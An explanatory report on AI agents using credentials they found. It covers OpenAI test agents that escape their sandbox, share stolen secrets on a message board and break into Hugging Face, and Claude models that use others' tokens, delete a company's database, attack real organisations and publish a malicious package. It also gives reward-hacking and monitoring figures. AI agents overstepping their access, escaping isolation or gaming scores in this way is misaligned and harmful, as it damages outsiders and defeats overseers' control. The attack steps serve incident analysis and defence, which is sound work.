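GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full administrator rights over the domain at only 12 organisations, however, or about 3 per cent of those identified, SC Media reported. This is a rare case in which investigators counted both the successes and the attempts that went no further. The figure isn't a success rate for found credentials, because the attacker may not have pursued every victim and may have taken over some of the 12 domains in other ways. Still, it suggests that the seven-minute case wasn't typical. Running hundreds of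 agents let the attacker try many organisations with little effort, and a few weak ones were enough to make that worthwhile.

A person remained involved here too. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files in which the agents recorded finished work, obstacles, ideas to try next and interruptions by the user. The attacker changed the code after failures and relaunched the agents in waves.

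Blackpoint Cyber found those files on servers that the attacker had left exposed. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, published by the firm Hunt.io in October 2026, also relies on folders the attacker left open. Much of Trend Micro's and Unit 42's evidence came from the same kind of carelessness. These attackers hadn't secured their own servers, even though they could direct an agent through someone else's network. More careful attackers may supervise their agents differently and get more out of the credentials those agents find.

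## How OpenAI's agents used found credentials against Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for anything that might improve their scores. They started with credentials that strangers had leaked online, then used others they found inside Hugging Face's systems.

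### A test that some agents couldn't pass

ExploitGym is an academic test with 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to build a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks have not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous security work. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

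Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But the agents exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, reached the internet through it and left each other messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

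The message board changes how the graph model applies, because agents that share what they find have one set of identities between them. A credential that any agent reads is available to all of them, and the others still have it after the agent that found it is shut down.

### Leaked tokens in May

Agents had first used someone else's Hugging Face token two months earlier, during training. On 13 May, an agent with permission to use the internet needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It searched in the usual ways, guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face, and looked there using a user's token that was already exposed online. OpenAI doesn't report whether the agent found the file.

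This small episode resembles everyday work more than the July attack does, because the task had nothing to do with security and the agent turned to the token only after it got stuck.

On 26 May, agents in another training run found six exposed Hugging Face tokens. This time the agents used the tokens to write as well as read, creating a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

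In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the internal software service. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to the test, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity caused the service to fail on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that the persistent model had been in training since 11 June and could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. Revoking the credentials didn't undo anything the model had learned from using them.

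### Fourteen users' credentials

By 8 July agents were back on the internet. The next day they found a leaked login in a public archive of pasted text. It was for an account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name. They first used the login 45 minutes later, and went on to store files and stolen credentials in the account.

On 10 July one agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, then posted the credentials to the message board.

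The agents tried to open accounts, which would have let them upload material, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen no attempt succeed. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Swarm traces' investigation of what the agents left on public websites, found that they had tried to build programs to solve the puzzles that block automated sign-ups. The leaked credentials gave them a way to upload without opening an account.

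These 14 credentials barely count as discovered credentials, since the agents found them on a page that anyone could open. But they show that an agent with internet access can read much more than its user's files, including whatever strangers have leaked. It may also search through that material more persistently than a person would.

### Secrets on a production worker

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw to make a server return the contents of its own files. One file held the environment variables of a worker, the program that processes datasets, and these variables included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

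The agent hadn't yet run any code on Hugging Face's machines, but it had read a file containing credentials. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after the first successful read, and every agent there could then use them. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol later read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models, and to do so it only had to take a production credential from the board and log in.

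That afternoon an agent used a second flaw to run commands on a worker. Over the following days agents ran code on 41 production workers, which gave them more places to look for credentials.

### From one worker to administrator rights

The workers ran on rented cloud machines, so they could get temporary machine credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a set and used it to log in as one of the machines in the cluster, the group of machines that Hugging Face manages together. The agent could read information about that machine and its own container, but the system blocked its attempts to list more of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets.

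That is how a narrowly scoped credential should work, but agents running the research model got much further from a similar position. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology company's summary of the victim's report, the agents used a machine's identity to request new tokens for service accounts. Hatagale (2026), in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, adds that a service account for managing storage had permission to start containers anywhere in the cluster. The agents used such access to gain root on the underlying machines. The machine credential was narrow but could be exchanged for broader access, which an owner will miss by checking only what a credential opens directly.

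The most powerful credential the agents found was a connector credential for an internal tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. The tool logged in to several clusters with the same credential, and someone had mistakenly given the tool's account unrestricted administrator rights. Late on Saturday, an agent read the credential from a cluster's stored secrets and used it. Hatagale reports that one stored object exposed 136 keys, and that the agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

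noze dates the administrator access to 22:43, but OpenAI says the agents read the credential shortly before midnight and that the first result was a read-only inventory with administrator-level reach. By early Sunday, agents had also started containers in two connected clusters, and at least one container had access to the underlying machine's files. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one container to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

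The agents' first moves weren't especially fast compared with those of human intruders. Going by noze's time for the root access, the agents took almost four hours to get from their first command on a worker to root on a machine. ReliaQuest found that human intruders took an average of 34 minutes to make their first lateral move, though many of them started with powerful credentials and the agents had to find theirs.

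The agents' advantage was that they could pursue several credentials at once, while a lone intruder would have had to choose which to pursue first. Between 19:32 and 21:06 that Saturday, the agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories, extracted a key for its internal network and confirmed that a token for its messaging system worked.

### The VPN key and the signing key

The cluster's stored secrets included a key that could enrol new machines in the internal network, a VPN. The agents used it to add a compromised Hugging Face machine and, on Sunday night, an outside server that they had taken over. They could then download source code that Hugging Face's network rules kept from outsiders.

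It is unclear how widely the agents moved through the VPN. Hatagale reports 181 enrolments during the campaign, whereas noze takes 181 to be the number of devices the agents reached. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, argues that the risk could have been reduced by "workload identity federation", in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on, so nobody has to store a long-lived key for it. Tailscale has a product to defend, but its proposal would remove one kind of credential that an intruder could find in a list of secrets.

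The agents also found a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. They could use it to make tokens that the company's systems accepted as genuine. The tokens were short-lived, but the agents could always make another. On 12 July an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, an older security test from the same group of researchers as ExploitGym.

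Hatagale recommends keeping signing keys in a service that signs tokens without releasing the keys. Removing an intruder would then end their access, whereas a copied key keeps working until the owner replaces it.

### What the agents took and what they left

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from logs the company retrieved from the outside server. The companion replay contains 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, including some from before the agents reached Hugging Face. Of these actions, 7,677 fell on the Saturday. Hatagale counts only 56 that copied data out, and most of the rest did not advance the attack.

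The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym or CyberGym, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and said the company's published software was clean.

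Hugging Face's own losses were larger. OpenAI lists four private code repositories, credentials for databases and cloud accounts, several kinds of messaging token and dozens of keys for outside services. Swarm traces found that agents had searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test. One agent also proposed a change to the company's source code and set off an automated build, but nobody merged the change. OpenAI describes an unauthorised branch that was later deleted, which may explain why noze reports that a review found none.

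The agents had administrator rights on several clusters and could have done far more damage. They sent destructive cloud commands only in a test mode, which reports whether a command would be allowed without carrying it out, and Hatagale sees this as "deliberate restraint". Hatagale also reports that the cloud accounts denied every real change the agents attempted, so permissions also limited the damage. The agents were less restrained elsewhere. They started containers on Hugging Face's clusters, and a week later they created public entry points into part of OpenAI's own network.

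The agents also exposed the stolen credentials to other people, which an agent can do even when it wants only to pass a test. They used public websites to store and pass on their work, and Swarm traces decoded more than 80,000 fragments that had stayed online for over two months. Some contained Hugging Face keys. The company had revoked those keys in July, but an owner can revoke only the keys it knows about, so others can keep working. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered.

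Both companies have reasons to present the damage as limited. Their accounts support each other to some extent, since Hugging Face worked from its own systems and the logs it had seized, while OpenAI used its own records. Hugging Face confirmed that the fragments from public websites matched what it had found. But no independent investigator has published a check of everything the agents reached, and OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that question.

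### Which steps needed a software flaw

The table separates obtaining each credential from using it. Once the agents had the credentials, most of the doors opened with an ordinary login.

| Where the credential lay | Credential | What it opened | New flaw needed to obtain it | ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet, in May | A user's token | Hugging Face, to look for a file | None | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
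| Public dataset | 14 users' credentials | Accounts that could upload data | None | Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| Worker's environment | Production credentials | Protected data and cloud storage | One that let agents read files | Credentials In Files (T1552.001) |
| Metadata service | Temporary machine credentials | The cluster, as that machine | One that let agents run code | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) |
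| Cluster's stored secrets | Shared connector credential | Administrator access to clusters | None | Container API (T1552.007) |
| Cluster's stored secrets | VPN key | Internal network | None | External Remote Services (T1133) |
| Cluster's stored secrets | Signing key | Storage, through forged tokens | None | Private Keys (T1552.004) and Forge Web Credentials (T1606) |

Most of these labels come from Hatagale. Hatagale doesn't list Container API, but that label fits the connector credential, which an agent read through the interface that manages the containers. Unsecured Credentials doesn't quite fit the first two rows, because the agents found those credentials on public pages.

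noze concludes that "the chain broke on identities, not on code". That is only half right. The agents needed flaws to leave OpenAI's test environment in July and again to get inside Hugging Face. Without the second set, the 14 credentials would have given them only what those 14 users could do. After that, excessive permissions and readable secrets took them most of the way. The prediction that leftover credentials matter more than software flaws therefore holds for the spread inside Hugging Face but not for the entry.

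This also makes it uncertain how well the incident predicts what an office agent could do. An office agent wouldn't need to exploit the first flaws, but it would usually start with less access than an agent running code on a production server. Whether it could reach anything like the connector credential would depend on what its user could read.

The intrusion is evidence that an owner can't judge how much access a secret gives by the importance of the machine it's stored on. The agents reached credentials for whole clusters through workers that prepared datasets for display. Hugging Face's disclosure says that linking several suspicious signals revealed the compromise, but Hatagale reports that the alert wasn't marked urgent enough to page the on-call team. The busiest part of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face didn't cut off the agents until Monday.

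### The key left in storage at OpenAI

OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, another group of agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems. These agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra.

On 13 July agents used a flaw to steal the key that the internal software service used to sign administrator tokens. They left the key, and what was needed to decrypt it, where anyone connected to the service could read them. On 19 July a second group of agents found the key there, made a new administrator token and logged in without having to use the flaw. CISA's red team similarly got into one network through a web shell that an earlier exercise had probably left behind.

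Agents took other credentials from a compromised machine that day and used them to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret storage service, including some belonging to its security monitoring. Agents also used a publicly known flaw to get root access on an underlying machine. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, and the agents read the secrets between those times.

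While cleaning up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the agents' storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its attacker had stolen them. This overlap led the companies to begin connecting their investigations.

### Why the agents used the credentials

Hundreds of agents joined the attack. Their records suggest that they used the credentials to try to get a better test score, not because they wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake. Hugging Face inferred that they meant to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

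The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the group's efforts, and because they tended to help other agents. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, some only briefly.

That isn't the rate at which AI agents use credentials they find. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the board, and those had usually received an impossible task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. An agent with a solvable task may have had no reason to look for a password.

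Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular update time, although the website offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI wanted the model to be persistent, but a persistent agent keeps searching for other options when the permitted ones run out.

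Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. Their figures are estimates because they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. But they had access to the attacking agents' reasoning, so they are a better source on motive than Hugging Face, which had to infer it from the agents' actions.

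Customers don't normally use OpenAI's models under these conditions. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and the test measured attacks on infrastructure rather than the use of a found password. A reduction that large would be valuable, but it might protect less than it seems to when agents can share what they find, since a single agent found the 14 credentials and passed them to the rest.

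## Agents that used credentials they came across in other tests and at work

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a security test, and many had tasks that no model had solved. Most agents do ordinary work, such as fixing a program or looking something up in company documents. In a few published cases, agents doing such work used a credential nobody had given them, and in one of these cases a company lost its live database. Developers rarely publish how often an agent finds a credential and leaves it alone, so nobody can calculate a rate from these cases.

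### A misplaced token at Anthropic

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, which describes how they tested it and what went wrong. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two cases of misused tokens.

In one case, a user asked the model to make a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Papirus recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* that the model searched the system instead of asking the user for credentials, found another person's access token in a place where it shouldn't have been, and used it. In the other case, the model needed an internal knowledge base but had no tool for reaching it. It used a Slack token it found on the machine to message a Slackbot, an automated account in the company's chat.

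Both times, the model lacked access and treated that as a technical fault to work around. But missing access can also mean that nobody has decided to give the agent access. GitHub attributes actions taken with a personal access token to the token's owner, so if an agent used a colleague's token, the colleague could appear to have proposed a change they had never seen.

The American Bazaar reports that in testing the model also sent emails without approval and used tools it hadn't explicitly been given. This wider habit of acting without asking supports the earlier point that an agent can misuse a credential without seeking the access it gives.

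Anthropic also saw a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, use low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. This is more worrying than coming across a stray token, because the model was looking for secrets that people hadn't carelessly left exposed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but "new" means relative to earlier models, some of which had misused tokens.

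### The database at PocketOS

In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted a live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026), the agent was doing routine development work when it found a token for Railway, the company's hosting service, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the data.

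When Crane asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a practice copy of the system, and hadn't checked, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. It also said it had broken a project rule against running destructive git commands without an explicit request. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule's wording didn't cover a deletion through Railway's interface, though its purpose obviously did.

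The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because an agent asked to explain a disaster may produce a plausible story that has little to do with what caused it to act. When Anthropic questioned its own models about security incidents, their answers changed with the wording of the question.

BestHub reports that the token had root-level permissions and that nothing separated one environment from another. The agent's guess would have been correct if the token had been limited to the practice copy, and even a wrong guess would have been harmless if the token had not allowed the agent to delete volumes.

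These reports all draw on Crane's own account, so they don't confirm one another, and Crane had reason to stress the failings of his suppliers. The sequence is still believable. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents likewise used a stranger's exposed token when it couldn't find a file it needed, but it caused no reported damage.

### Four break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic has also investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, Anthropic gave the model a capture-the-flag task, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but Fortune (2026) reports that a configuration mistake involving the testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

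| Model | Obstacle | Credentials | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for ending the task didn't work | A password listed in a file | Became administrator of an outsider's system, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the hidden text on the intended target | Credentials extracted during the attack on a real company with almost the same name | Opened a database, downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account |
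| Internal research model | The exercise shut down its target after 24 hours | Access tokens and passwords | Broke into a neighbouring organisation's system, copied files and installed a remote-control script |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required an account on a public software library | Credentials found in the exercise, and later a security firm's | Reached the internet, published a malicious package and opened the firm's live database |

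The early Opus 4.6 incident is the clearest example of an agent using a discovered credential. The model already had access to the outsider's machine when it opened a file, read a password and used it to gain administrator rights.

Mythos 5 got the security firm's credentials differently. It had read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and collect the credentials of whoever installed it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and most email providers required a phone number. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

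Fifteen outside systems installed the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that test new packages in isolation. One firm's scanner leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's database. The model stole these credentials by setting a trap, which a model with only read access couldn't have done.

Besides reused credentials, Sophos lists weak passwords, an exposed debugging page and services that required no login as ways into these organisations. Some of the passwords may therefore have been guessed.

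As in the controlled tests, the models were instructed to attack, so these incidents are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday work. Their error was using the credentials on systems unrelated to the exercise.

### A token that a website gave to visitors

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four groups of less serious actions on real websites and servers. As Anthropic describes them, three don't depend on credentials: exploiting a software flaw to run commands, submitting a sensitive form, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages.

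The remaining group involves data protected by a token or a fee. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, says that Claude reused access tokens. In a Georgia case that appears to belong to this group, however, Claude requested a token rather than finding one. It was collecting public data for an internal statistics project and wanted vote counts that the state normally provides for a fee. An old version of the state's website issued tokens to visitors, and Claude used one to get the data without paying, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026). It retrieved vote totals, not individual voters' records.

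The site gave the token to anyone who asked, so Claude didn't have to discover a secret. The case still resembles the GitHub one because the model ran into a restriction and looked for another way to finish the job.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model's mistake was therefore one the instructions didn't forbid, though a single run can't show that the ban on logins made a difference.

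### Why the models went ahead

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was the company's first account of the break-ins. Anthropic then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had largely abandoned that explanation for Mythos 5 after rerunning parts of the transcripts. The researchers started from a point shortly before a harmful action, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times.

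When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, clearer evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 per cent to about 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without this evidence. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of reruns.

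Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model's belief that it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse for continuing than the cause, although Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state were inconclusive.

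Opus 4.7 had no such excuse, since it recognised that the company was real. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the website. None of the four prompts had said which systems the model was allowed to attack. The reruns therefore tested signs of permission as well as signs of reality:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
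|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, almost all reading only |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Unclear permission explains this incident much better than confusion about what was real. It probably explains the token cases too, because a token in a file doesn't show who may use it, and if a server accepts it, the agent has no reason to think it has done anything wrong. Without prompting, the model considered ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, but when researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's live system, it admitted every time that nobody had.

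All four models had got stuck, and they seem to have gone looking because they were persistent. Permission doesn't explain why they looked. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to use only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent if it had worked for three more turns since then.

This suggests that a rule a developer writes once at the start of a project, as at PocketOS, may have lost its effect by the time an agent finds a token, which could be hundreds of steps later. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers inserted the reminder when the model was already doing harm. A rule the model had followed from the beginning might last longer.

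### Agents that stopped or tried to

The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, and said the company was outside its task. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so the original stop may have been largely luck.

Permission to give up worked far better. Researchers told the same model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task when it lost the target, and seven more times later, but the command didn't work because of a bug in Anthropic's software.

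Some of the apparent eagerness to use credentials comes from tasks that an agent can neither finish nor quit. An office agent can usually stop and report that it lacks access. The GitHub case is therefore harder to excuse, because Opus 4.6 could have asked its user.

This evidence includes almost no cases of agents asking for access, because when an agent says it isn't logged in, the user logs it in and nobody writes a report.

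### Figures that look like rates

After its first search missed one of the four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is weak evidence that agents rarely use credentials they find, because many of those agents probably never came across one, and the scan was looking for serious attacks and might not have counted the use of a colleague's GitHub token. When Anthropic widened its search to milder cases, it found the ones it reported in October. According to Rijo, that report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts or the share of runs affected.

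*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings on Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If a task takes 200, a rate just under 0.01 per cent could affect up to one task in 50. The figure also covers restrictions unrelated to credentials.

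Figures are much higher in simulations because researchers design them to tempt the model. In coding, data and server-maintenance tasks that a model couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 per cent of runs, Opus 4.6 in 56 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. Those actions included breaking into outsiders' systems, but Anthropic didn't count the use of credentials separately. It also cautions that the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

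One simulation did require a stolen credential. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack in which the model had to make a server leak a token and then use the token to read a private dataset. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encourage reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended methods). That version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, which supports the idea that training can teach a model to treat other people's credentials as a means to an end. The released models' result is less general than it looks, because Anthropic had told them that exploiting an unrelated flaw wouldn't count as a solution, and developers seldom say anything similar when they ask for a bug fix.

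Anthropic produced almost all these figures itself and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the four incidents.

### Restrictions added afterwards

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. It also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. After the Georgia case, it added measures to block similar actions. These changes mostly limit where an agent can connect and what it can do there, but they don't reduce the number of access tokens in the files it can read.

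Auto mode in Claude Code addresses the problem in everyday work more directly, because its reviewing model could stop the agent from using a token it has already read. In Anthropic's retrospective test, auto mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

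The figure was only 7 per cent for the internal research model. Anthropic suggests that this attack looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode's instructions tell the reviewing model to allow. The reviewing model could also mistake the use of a found token on a developer's laptop for ordinary work, since developers often log in to databases as part of their job.
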